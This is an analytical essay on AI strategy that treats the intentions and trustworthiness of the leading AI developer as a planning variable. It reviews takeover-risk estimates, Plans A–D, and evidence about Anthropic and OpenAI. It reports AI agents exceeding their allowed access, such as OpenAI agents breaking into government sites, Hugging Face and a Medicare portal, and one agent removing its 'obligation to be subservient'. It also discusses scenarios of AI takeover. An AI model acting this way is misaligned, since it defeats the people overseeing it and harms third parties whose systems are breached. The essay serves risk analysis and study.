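# Intentions and trustworthiness of the leading AI actor as a strategic variable

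## What AI strategy maps assume about whoever is ahead

The intentions and trustworthiness of the leading AI actor are a variable in AI strategy, the study of what companies and governments should do as AI approaches and passes human ability. The leader is the company, state or group with the most capable AI at a given time. It is trustworthy to the extent that it has acceptable goals, is careful and competent, and remains subject to checks such as courts and regulators.

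An AI strategy map recommends a course of action for each combination of conditions. Most maps cover how far ahead the leader is, how fast AI is improving, and whether attackers or defenders gain more from it, but they tend to leave the leader's character unstated. An author usually has a particular leader in mind, often a fairly careful American company or a democratic government, and writes advice that suits it. If someone else is ahead, the same advice may achieve nothing or make matters worse.

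### Basic terms

A lead is the time the nearest rival would need to reach the leader's present capability. In *Advanced AI*, a set of scenarios for the think tank Centre for Future Generations, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) imagine a company called FrontierAI that builds a reliable AI agent in 2027. A competitor matches it four months later, so FrontierAI's lead was about four months.

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, and it affects how much a lead matters. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, includes a scenario in which companies race at nearly full speed. According to the summary in *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), AI takes over coding in early 2030, and superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field, follows about a year later. By late 2030,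 AI software research in this scenario runs at least 250 times as fast as today. At that speed, a three-month lead equals more than sixty years of research at today's pace, while in a slow takeoff the same lead might mean only a somewhat better product.

The offence–defence balance describes whether a given level of AI helps attackers or defenders more. In a July 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, AI Futures Project director Daniel Kokotajlo said he expects well-funded defenders with better AI to withstand most criminals and terrorists. Bioweapons may be the exception, because a single terrorist with an effective pathogen could start an outbreak that even far richer defenders can't contain. The case for preventing others from ever building the dangerous system looks stronger the more the balance favours attackers.

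A decisive strategic advantage is one large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. Kokotajlo gives the example of Russia, whose government relies on nuclear weapons and would have reason to panic if a rival's AIs might soon find a counter to them. A state with both such a counter and an economy run by superintelligent AI would be very hard for anyone to resist.

A pivotal act is one action by one actor that ends the danger of others building catastrophic AI. For example, a leader might use its AI to hack and disable every rival's data centres. In a pivotal process, many people and institutions achieve the same end. Governments might, for instance, agree to count each other's AI chips and inspect each other's data centres. Strategists disagree about whether anyone should ever attempt a pivotal act.

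Loss of control and human takeover are both bad outcomes, but they need separate names because a strategy can prevent one and cause the other. Loss of control means that AI systems, not any humans, hold decisive power. Human takeover means that one person or a small group holds it through AI.

### What a lead is supposed to buy

The usual advice follows fairly directly from these terms. A leader with a large lead can use the extra time for safety work instead of further capability, or it can act decisively to stop its rivals from building anything dangerous. A leader with a small lead has neither option. If it slows down alone, the runner-up will pass it and may be less careful, so it should seek an agreement under which everyone slows down together.

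In Kokotajlo's rough outline of the American options, the US can use up its lead over China, but then its safety rules can't slow it down by more than a few months, or China gets ahead. It can sabotage Chinese projects to keep them from catching up. To get much more time than that, it has to make a deal.

The arithmetic behind this advice is sound. A leader that is nine months ahead and pauses for six is still three months ahead, provided the rival has not sped up or copied its work. But the arithmetic only shows what the leader is able to do, and the advice also relies, at more than one point, on what the leader is willing to do.

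A lead improves safety only if the leader wants to use it for safety work. Nine months is also long enough to train the next model, win customers and pull further ahead, and a company with investors to satisfy will be tempted to do that instead. If the leader prefers those uses, a longer lead will increase its capabilities without improving safety. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, an essay that favours stopping the race by international agreement, describes the US spending its whole lead on safety as the "optimistic alternative case".

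The leader also has to stop when it should, and it will face that decision when it has the most to lose by stopping. Hamamoto retells a story from AI 2040 in which the leading American company grudgingly pauses on the brink of fully automating AI research. Competitors catch up and China closes in. The companies then tell the president that they can devote a fifth of their computing power to safety and still move comfortably faster than China, and development resumes. Nobody in the story is malicious, but the people who judge whether it is safe to continue are the ones who lose most by waiting.

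A leader that has used its lead well, or has carried out a pivotal act, ends up with the strongest AI in the world and perhaps no rival able to check it. The leader then has to give power back. Technical success at intent alignment does not ensure this, because an AI that tries to do what the people controlling it want will serve a would-be dictator as faithfully as anyone else. Kokotajlo frames the issue as who gets to give the orders, and argues that once superintelligent systems command robot armies, the police and the armed services no longer hold the real force in a country. An ordinary government hands over power partly because it could not keep it by force, but a leader in control of such armies could.

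Each of these requirements adds to the risk of failure. *We need breadth first AI safety plans* points out that a plan that needs several things to be true at once fails if any one of them is false, and it counts eight such conditions in the safety plan that Google published in April 2025. Suppose a planner gives the leader an 80 percent chance of spending the lead, an 80 percent chance of stopping in time and an 80 percent chance of giving power back. If the three are independent, the chance of all three is about 51 percent. They are probably not independent, since a leader decent enough to do one is more likely to do the others, so the true figure lies between 51 and 80 percent, depending on how closely they go together. A map that takes all three for granted therefore leaves out at least a 20 percent chance of failure.

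People in the field have noticed this premise before. *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI*, an earlier strategy essay, lists "successful-but-careful AI projects" among four kinds of useful intervention, but concedes that much of its audience thinks such projects do more harm than good. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) objects to measures that reduce competition between AI providers or restrict advanced AI to "the blessed few". It accepts narrow safety restrictions that address measurable risks, and its concern is with proposals that work only if the few who keep access deserve it.

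### Greenblatt's Plans A to D

One well-known map, *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025), does include willingness. It orders scenarios by political will, meaning how much the people in charge will give up to reduce the danger of AI with the wrong goals, and by the lead time that such willingness makes available. In Plan A, strong international cooperation gives about ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, a leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months. In Plan D, a small team inside the company works with limited computing power and hardly any institutional support. Greenblatt adds a Plan E, in which almost no one makes any effort and the sensible thing is to work on raising political will. Greenblatt estimates the risk of AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A, rising to 75 percent under Plan E.

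AI 2040 reuses the plan letters but defines them somewhat differently. Its Plan B, for instance, includes sabotage of Chinese projects. Eli Lifland, a co-author, estimated how each plan would turn out. Lifland expresses little confidence in the exact numbers, but their order is informative. The table lists these estimates, as Hamamoto reports them, beside Greenblatt's lead times.

| Plan | Who must be willing | Time for safety work (Greenblatt) | Chance of no AI takeover (Lifland) | Chance of a great future (Lifland) |
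|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Several governments | About 10 years | 72% | 42% |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years | 50% | 25% |
| C | The leading company | 2–9 months | 40% | 20% |
| D | A small team inside it | Very little | 25% | 10% |

Plan C depends entirely on one company. Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, who both co-wrote AI 2040, developed the plan in a roadmap that accompanies the scenario. They explicitly assume that a "responsible AI company is in the lead", meaning one whose leadership will make large sacrifices to prevent AI takeover, such as slowing down for several months. The company is one to twelve months ahead of the competitors that would otherwise overtake it. By default, though, it leans towards pressing on and will accept a large risk of takeover to improve its chances of winning.

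The plan requires only modest virtue from the leading company, but it would not work with less. The length of the pause depends on the company's lead, so the pause will be shorter if other projects turn out to be more competitive. Greenblatt and Larsen recommend the plan but predict that something much less reasonable will happen. They think that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely result even if a company follows the plan.

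Plan D assumes the leading company is unwilling to pause, but the other strategic assumptions can stay the same. The company may still be six months ahead, takeoff may be just as fast, and attackers may have the same advantage over defenders. But the company keeps training stronger systems and its safety staff have no power to stop it, so no one can act on advice about when to pause. A small team can still do safety work with the resources it gets, and outsiders can try to make the company or the government care more.

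Estimates of the risk of AI takeover rise sharply when the leader stops being willing. Greenblatt puts the risk at about 20 percent under Plan C and about 45 percent under Plan D. Kokotajlo, according to Hamamoto, puts it at about 70 percent under Plan C and 90 percent under Plan D. Although the two disagree enormously about how dangerous AI is, both add 20 to 25 percentage points for the change in will. These are informed guesses that nobody can check against past cases, but a planner who accepts either set has to treat the leader's will as being as important as the lead itself.

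*The current bottleneck is political will* describes Plan D as roughly today's world, with perhaps ten people inside each company trying to put safety measures in place. All five AI 2040 authors who gave odds consider Plan D the most likely course, at 25 to 50 percent, compared with 10 to 20 percent for Plan C. The advice written for a responsible leader therefore applies to a scenario they consider less likely.

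Plan D also describes a rather mild kind of bad leader, a company that is hurried and inattentive but has no hostile intentions. Greenblatt's scale ranks scenarios by how much care is taken about misaligned AI, and such care is only one part of trustworthiness. A dictatorship that was terrified of losing control of its AI, and spent two years of its lead making sure it wouldn't, would rank somewhere near Plan B, among the better cases. The takeover estimates would also miss the problem, because they cover takeover by AI and not a regime using obedient AI to rule forever.

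Lifland's column for a great future partly makes up for this. If a great future requires that AI does not take over, about 58 percent of the outcomes without an AI takeover are great under Plan A (42 divided by 72), compared with 40 percent under Plan D. Human takeover is an obvious candidate for much of the remainder, but so are war and mismanagement, and the two columns alone don't show how much each contributes.

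*The current bottleneck is political will* makes a different objection, that Greenblatt's framework treats political will as fixed when people could be working to change it. Its author, who runs a think tank that lobbies policymakers, tells readers to discount the argument accordingly, but the point stands regardless. Greenblatt concludes from the probabilities that most effort should go into Plans C and D, especially into the staff and leadership of AI companies. If a campaign could move the world from Plan D towards Plan B, the probabilities behind that conclusion would change too. The essay reports that Greenblatt has since raised the estimate for Plan A from about 7 percent to about 19 percent, which makes the benefit of strong political will smaller but still large.

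### A map without intentions

The Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios, by Özcan and colleagues, vary the speed of AI progress and how concentrated the development of the most advanced systems is, but not the leader's intentions. *The future of AI*, the web edition of the study, describes progress as fast if AI takes over AI research and gradual if AI levels off into narrower tools. It describes development as centralised if a single dominant actor controls it and decentralised if several compete.

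A single dominant actor would occupy the same spot on the map whether it was an elected government under close supervision or a junta. The study seems to allow for the same position leading to different outcomes, since it gives every scenario two sharply different endings. In the Big AI scenario, a few American firms dominate the market. In one ending, tireless digital workers drive economic growth while labour and ethics fall behind. In the other, a handful of firms control AI so completely that even governments can't challenge them.

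The two axes leave out other factors besides intentions, and the study's full framework includes more of them. In the scenario where progress levels off, the ending depends on whether one huge training run succeeds. The same scenario includes a company, OmniAI, that has good intentions but not enough competence to carry them out. OmniAI, the competitor that caught up with FrontierAI, usually releases its models for anyone to download. This time it worries about misuse, so it holds back part of the software and adds protections against tampering. By December 2027 an outside research group has broken the protections, and a wave of automated hacking follows.

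Leaving intentions out also has an advantage. The study's conclusions concern resilience, and a government can pursue stronger cybersecurity, sturdier institutions and economies that can absorb a shock whoever is ahead. The omission becomes a problem when someone uses a map of this type to argue that development should be centralised because one project is easier to make safe than ten. The argument may be right about safety, but it also contains an assumption about who runs that project, which the map has no variable to represent.

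### Putting someone else in the leader's place

A simple substitution test can reveal what any strategy assumes about the leading AI actor. An analyst lists the strategy's recommendations and notes who has to act on each one and what they have to want. The analyst then puts the least trusted plausible actor in the lead and goes through the list again. Some recommendations will still do good, others will do nothing because the new leader ignores them, and a few will do harm. The test resembles what the AI Futures Project calls scenario scrutiny, in which a proposal's author writes a detailed, plausible story of how it succeeds. The group argues that most proposals fail this exercise. The substitution test differs in that it keeps the plan the same and changes the leader.

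A strategy has to consider as plausible leaders both the companies now near the front and anyone who could take over the leading project during the period it covers, whether by law, by a boardroom vote or by force. The leading system can change hands without any rival catching up. In AI 2040's Plan B, the US government merges the major American labs into one project under the president's ultimate control, and Kokotajlo already sees the beginnings of a power struggle between AI companies and the government.

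If the responsible company in the Plan C roadmap were replaced by one whose chief executive wants above all to be first, the recommendation to pause at a certain level of capability would be ignored. The roadmap also suggests that AI could do weapons research to extend the lead, and mentions that a leader might stop its competitors by hacking them or by obtaining rules that bar everyone else from building AI. Those options would now have the opposite effect, removing rivals who might have restrained the company without producing any safety work in return. Two other suggestions would still be useful: showing governments what AI can do and building the technology to verify international agreements. But the new leader would have little reason to pursue either, so somebody else would have to. Imagining a different leader often shows, as it does here, that a recommendation is still sound but has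 been assigned to the wrong people.

Which parts of the plan fail depends on which actor is substituted as leader. The frightened dictatorship from earlier might pause for longer than any company would, but the assumption that it will share power afterwards fails. So it is worth running the test with more than one candidate, and also with the strategy's preferred leader after different people have taken charge of it.

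The substitution test can mislead planners if they get used to treating all rivals as villains. An American planner who always puts Beijing in the leader's place will conclude that Beijing must never lead, a Chinese planner will conclude the same about Washington, and both will race. AI 2040's Plan B describes this process without blaming either country, since each escalates because it fears that the other will get there first. Greenblatt and Larsen offer a good corrective in the roadmap for Plan C, where they consider whether a responsible leader should simply stop, let itself be overtaken and give its safety methods to whoever comes next. They allow that competitors might not use the methods properly, but warn that this objection is a "potentially self serving argument". The substitution test explores what happens if the leader is bad, and judging whether a particular rival is bad requires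 separate evidence about that rival.

Trust also comes in degrees and depends on what the leader is being trusted to do. The responsible company in the Plan C roadmap will slow down for months but will also gamble on takeover to win, so neither "trustworthy" nor "untrustworthy" describes it. A leader can have good aims and poor security, or be thoroughly competent and accountable to no one. Recommendations also differ in how much they demand. A company that would never accept a two-year halt may well agree to two months, and one that can't be relied on for even that may still let outside inspectors in if the law requires it and the fines are large enough.

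## How to judge whether a leader can be trusted

Whether a leader can be trusted depends on the answers to five questions: what it wants, how much risk it accepts on other people's behalf, how competent it is, who can stop it, and how long the other four answers will hold. A planner who asks only whether a company or government is "responsible" tends to answer one of these questions and assume the answer applies to the rest.

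### The five questions

A leader's wishes are the hardest part to observe. They include its plans for AI and what it would do with power over everyone else. A chief executive who secretly hoped to rule would publish much the same essays about curing disease as one who didn't.

Even a leader with good aims may risk other people's lives to achieve them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, writes that the right choices can make the risks of AI very small. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, answers that making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. Both want AI to be safe, but they disagree about how much risk would remain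 if companies build at the pace Amodei has in mind. People outside the companies bear that risk whoever is right.

Competence means being able to do what one intends, and noticing when one has failed. In the middle of 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) got into websites of the US Department of Commerce and the US stock market regulator. According to Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, OpenAI did not notice, and researchers at Transluce, an independent lab, found the intrusions. Görgen also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI employees had warned management that nobody was adequately monitoring new models during testing, and that managers told them the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. A company can mean well and still monitor its tests poorly because it is rushing to release a model. But competence isn't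 always reassuring, because it makes a leader with bad aims more dangerous.

People with the formal power to stop a leader may not be able to do so in practice. OpenAI's leadership can override the company's own Safety Advisory Group, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on AI companies from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear which body could halt a release against the executives' wishes. OpenAI's board fired chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023 but rehired him within the week, according to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026). The US government had more success in June 2026, when it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days.

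Judgements about a leader's trustworthiness can go out of date. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models and began to seek defence partnerships, so a planner still relying on their 2024 policies would misjudge where all four stand on military use.

The answers can also differ within one company. Anthropic was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, so it refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract. Interviewers later asked Amodei about the company's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He admitted that he didn't know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use stayed within Anthropic's limits because a human made the final decision. The refusal is fairly good evidence of what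 the company wants, but Amodei's admission suggests that it can't always see how customers use its product.

### Ranking the evidence

Evidence that a leader is trustworthy is stronger if an untrustworthy leader would find it hard to produce. Statements are the easiest to fake, followed by published commitments, then acts that require the leader to give something up, and finally checks that outsiders can enforce.

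A leader can easily claim to be cautious without being so. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that Anthropic had tried to put "caution over speed and prudence over profit", and a reckless company could publish the same words. The Future of Life Institute found that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match how those companies did business or what they told legislators. Still, employees and journalists can hold leaders to what they have said. A leader's refusal to make even this easy claim is also informative. Leaders of the French company Mistral consistently play down the risks of advanced AI and sometimes dismiss them, and people who don't believe in a danger are unlikely to slow down for it.

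Published commitments are more specific, so outsiders can tell when a company breaks or rewrites one. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to danger thresholds, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the voluntary system began to erode before governments had a durable replacement. The pledges didn't bind the companies, but the retreat was visible because they were in writing. Vague wording removes that benefit. The companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds or a clear account of who decides, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has broken them.

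A leader's sacrifice of money, time or position is evidence of trustworthiness only to the extent that a less trustworthy leader would have refused to make it, so a large sacrifice isn't necessarily good evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, the largest platform for open AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that, according to Altman, the breach forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. The pause was presumably a large sacrifice, but even a careless company might have paused after such a public break-in. Leaders also choose when their sacrifices begin and end. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made this complaint to Fortune (2026) about earlier temporary slowdowns, and asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of one-off decisions.

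A leader can't fake a check that it doesn't control. Anthropic has invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to examine its work, and Amodei compares such monitoring to the supervision of banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank regulators are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties, whereas a company can tell an evaluator it invited to leave. But even an enforceable order that takes a model off the market doesn't necessarily stop the company from using it internally or training the next one. Enforceable checks are also only as trustworthy as whoever enforces them, and they reveal little about the leader's character, although they make it matter less.

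Some evidence moves up the ranking over time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asks for a government power to block dangerous models, including Anthropic's own, and says the company helped pass transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. Asking for regulation is only a statement, and spending money on lobbying makes it somewhat costlier. Once the law passes, it is a check that no longer depends on the goodwill of the person who asked for it. Critics suspect "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies shape the rules to suit themselves, so the content of each law matters more than who supported it.

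### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that make up a trained model. No incident prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says that Anthropic decided to require a higher standard than it had then reached. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities teams to safety-related work.

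Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in the AI Futures Project's model, which Lifland describes, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, an estimate he thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues.

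Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to develop further ones. Lifland predicts that keeping this up throughout takeoff would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, but it also uses the AI Futures Project's model, so it doesn't independently support Lifland's prediction. Gould and Bostock say the delay is short because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

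The estimate of 2 to 3 days leaves out whatever the security and alignment work achieves in the meantime, so it doesn't show that the delay is useless. But it does help show how much Anthropic sacrificed. If dangerous capabilities arrive 2 or 3 days later, the company has given up about that much of its lead in the part of the race that matters most. The commercial sacrifice is probably larger, since a flagship product may reach customers weeks later than planned. Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, eleven days after they began trading, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), though share prices move for many reasons and Anthropic could not have counted on the rise.

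METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

A simple calculation shows how much an act like this should change an observer's confidence in a leader. Suppose that 70 percent of trustworthy leaders would make a given sacrifice, and that 30 percent of untrustworthy ones would too, perhaps for the publicity. The observer initially thinks the leader is as likely to be trustworthy as not. Out of 100 such leaders, 50 would be trustworthy and 50 untrustworthy, and the sacrifice would be made by 35 of the first group and 15 of the second. Since 35 of the 50 leaders who make the sacrifice are trustworthy, an observer who sees the leader make it should be 70 percent confident that the leader is trustworthy. If the leader had the opportunity and didn't take it, that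 confidence should fall to 30 percent.

The result depends heavily on how many untrustworthy leaders would do the same thing. If the step demands so little sacrifice, or is so popular, that 60 percent of them would take it, confidence rises only from 50 to about 54 percent. The result also depends on the observer's initial confidence. With the original figures, an observer who begins at 20 percent ends at about 37 percent, so two people can read the evidence identically and still disagree. Nobody has measured any of these rates for AI companies, and there are too few companies to do so. The calculation is useful mainly for locating the disagreement. Admirers and critics of Anthropic can agree that a careful company would have delayed, but they disagree about whether a careless one would have too.

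A second costly step would raise the estimate from 70 percent to about 84 percent, but only if it were independent of the first. Amodei announced the delay, the staff transfers and the 14-day wait in the same essay. A company that wanted good publicity might do all three together, so an observer should count them as little more than one step. Better evidence may come in January. Amodei has said Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety, and an extension while rivals released new models would be much harder to explain as publicity. Anthropic has also begun working with outside evaluators with roughly an employee's access, who could check whether the company had really delayed pretraining.

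### OpenAI's disclosed incidents

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. The first six reports under its new disclosure framework came out in September. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes one agent that removed an "obligation to be subservient". Four more reports followed in October. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI classed two of these incidents as critical, but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

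Disclosures like these are hard to score because a company that searches its records and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that does neither. If the public simply counts incidents, companies will learn to search less. OpenAI therefore deserves some credit for openness in publishing, although the incidents themselves count against its competence. It deserves more credit if it also publishes the cases that hurt it most.

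One such case began on 18 June, when an OpenAI research model got into a restricted statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that the model reached public and non-public files. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI's review found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Görgen writes that OpenAI learned of the breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September by writing to a public mailbox. A few days later, OpenAI published a list of incidents that left this one out.

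Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long' for OpenAI*). *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and texts that show delays among officials in Canberra too.

OpenAI notified the government twelve weeks after the breach, and the delay reflects two separate faults. Until August, OpenAI did not know what its model had done, which is a failure of competence that better monitoring could fix. From August to 10 September it knew but did not tell the government. The reason may have been reluctance or slow procedure, and a legal duty to report within days would help in either case. Simply judging OpenAI untrustworthy would miss the difference between the two faults. Twelve weeks is also longer than the two-month lead at the bottom of Greenblatt's range for Plan C, in which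 one company spends its own lead on safety. A company with a lead that short could use up all of it before anyone outside heard that something had gone wrong.

The figure of 19 is best read as a minimum, because it cannot include incidents that OpenAI has not noticed. Outsiders, rather than OpenAI, found the intrusions into the American government websites. The figure also cannot be used to compare OpenAI with companies that publish less.

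### Ratings of the main companies

Independent ratings save an observer from weighing every incident alone. The most recent broad one, the Future of Life Institute's index of July 2026, rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute gathered public documents, news reports and test results up to 3 June and sent each company a survey. Seven experts then assigned letter grades in the domains they knew best, using absolute standards and choosing how to weigh the indicators. The institute converted the grades to points, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, averaged them within each domain, and then averaged the domains. The table shows the overall results and those for two domains. Governance and accountability includes company structure and protection for whistleblowers, and existential safety covers plans and research for preventing the worst outcomes.

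| Company | Overall grade | Score | Governance and accountability | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C− | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

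The gaps between groups of companies are large enough to take seriously. The difference between 2.28 and 2.01 probably isn't, since the scores come from a few experts with different priorities. An average can also hide the weakness that matters most for a particular plan. Anthropic's C+ includes a B for governance and a D+ for existential safety, and the D+ is more relevant to whether Anthropic could handle superintelligence.

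The institute relies mostly on what companies disclose. It cannot verify their claims independently, so it has to assume that official reports are truthful. It concedes that poor transparency is hard to tell apart from poor practice. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered its survey. Companies earn credit on one indicator for answering the survey and on another for endorsing a public statement on superintelligence, so a careful but secretive company would lose marks. The grades mostly measure published practice, so they belong nearer the middle of the ranking of evidence than the top. They are some evidence about risk, competence and accountability, but very little about what a leader would do with power over everyone else.

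The evidence also predates the Medicare breach, the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's delay, which all happened after 3 June and had no effect on the grades.

*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a newer tracker of how models behave as autonomous agents. The models differed widely, and the worst results were among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These results help people choose a model, but a leader with terrible intentions can still have a well-behaved one.

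### How these judgments go wrong

The most common mistake is probably to favour one's own side, for example by treating a rival's late report as a cover-up but a friendly company's as an oversight. The index offers some protection against national bias, since its three failing companies come from the United States, China and Europe. It can still be biased, because standards built around voluntary publication suit American and European companies better, so its experts received a guide to Chinese regulation. One remedy is to write down the facts without names and decide what they prove before putting the names back. This is particularly worth doing when someone argues, as Amodei does, that a domestic company must win to keep authoritarian states from building advanced AI first.

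People also make the mistake of judging an organisation by one person, usually the chief executive, because chief executives write essays and give interviews. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) grants that Amodei's concern is genuine, but argues that his moral concerns and financial interests still diverge. Anthropic went ahead with its stock market listing in November and raised $81 billion. Critics make the same mistake when they distrust a company because of one person. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubts that the company's call to slow down is genuine because of Amodei's blog posts. An assessment with this flaw quotes one individual at length but doesn't establish who approves a training run. According to Görgen, OpenAI employees identified Greg Brockman as responsible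 for day-to-day security decisions, so a judgment based on Altman's interviews would be about the wrong person.

A judgment about a leader may be out of date if the evidence for it is older than the current board, owners or government. In the half year before the latest index, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and, for the first time, didn't answer the survey, while Meta rose from sixth to fourth. Anthropic now has public shareholders, which it didn't have when it made most of its promises. Each judgment should therefore have a date and a list of events that would cancel it, such as a new chief executive, a state takeover or a rewritten safety policy.

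The last mistake, and the most serious for anyone planning around a large lead, is to assume that a leader who behaves well under outside pressure would also behave well without it. Almost everything known about today's AI companies comes from a period when customers, courts, employees and competitors could punish them. Amodei argues that responsible companies set off a "Race to the Top", in which recruits and customers reward good practices and other companies copy them. If that is right, much of the good behaviour depends on recruits and customers being able to choose another company. A leader with a decisive strategic advantage would not face that pressure. To spot this mistake, an observer can ask, for each piece of evidence, what would have happened to the leader if it had behaved badly. If the answer is always a lawsuit, a scandal or a lost contract, the record reveals very little about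 how the leader would behave without that pressure.

Observers can also trust a company too little. Some companies weakened their pledges to pause because competitors might not pause with them, and such a company might become more careful if it were far enough ahead. It is hard to know in advance whether it would. The closest thing to a test is a small episode in which nobody was in a position to punish the leader. OpenAI had one between August and 10 September, when it knew about the Medicare breach and the Australian government did not.

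## When the leader is a reckless company

A reckless company accepts or misjudges a risk to other people. It doesn't want the bad outcome, unlike a leader that sets out to rule or to harm. A company might estimate that its next model has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and train it anyway, because it would keep the profits while everyone would bear the harm. Another company might train the same model because it believes the chance is 0.1 percent. If the true figure is 10 percent, both are reckless. Better evidence might stop the second company, but the first already knows the risk and needs a different incentive.

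A company can be reckless towards others while sensibly pursuing its own interests. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI labs that compete for a commercial prize and would all be ruined by a catastrophe. Each lab gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. Gan borrows a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A shared limit on research, set only to benefit the labs, would stretch takeoff to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4 percent. The figures are illustrative, but the labs in the model would choose the slower pace out of self-interest if they could bind each other to it.

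The contest for the prize explains about 65 percent of the difference in risk in that scenario. The rest comes from the danger each lab imposes on the others. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75 percent, the contest explains only 44 percent. A bigger lead might ease the contest, but it wouldn't make the leader care about harm to anyone else.

### How much safety a lead buys

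*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) makes the standard mathematical case for wanting the leader to be well ahead. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which measures how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a level of 0.7 leaves a 30 percent chance of a disaster for everyone.

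A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds instead, the team gets 1 minus its enmity, which is how much it dislikes a rival's victory. An enmity of 0 means the team doesn't mind who wins, and an enmity of 1 means it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that every team knows how capable the others are. The leader is ahead of the runner-up by a gap *d* and chooses a safety level *s*. The runner-up can win only by making up the gap with fewer precautions, so its own safety level has to be just below *s − d*. That is also its chance of success, so undercutting the leader is worth about *s − d*. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the runner-up's enmity. The runner-up therefore undercuts if

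*s − d* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d / e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing, so it sets its safety to *d / e*, the gap divided by enmity, or to 1 if *d / e* is greater than 1. This matches the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give. The runner-up chooses a safety level at which it would win if the leader were any more cautious. Neither team can then do better by changing its choice alone.

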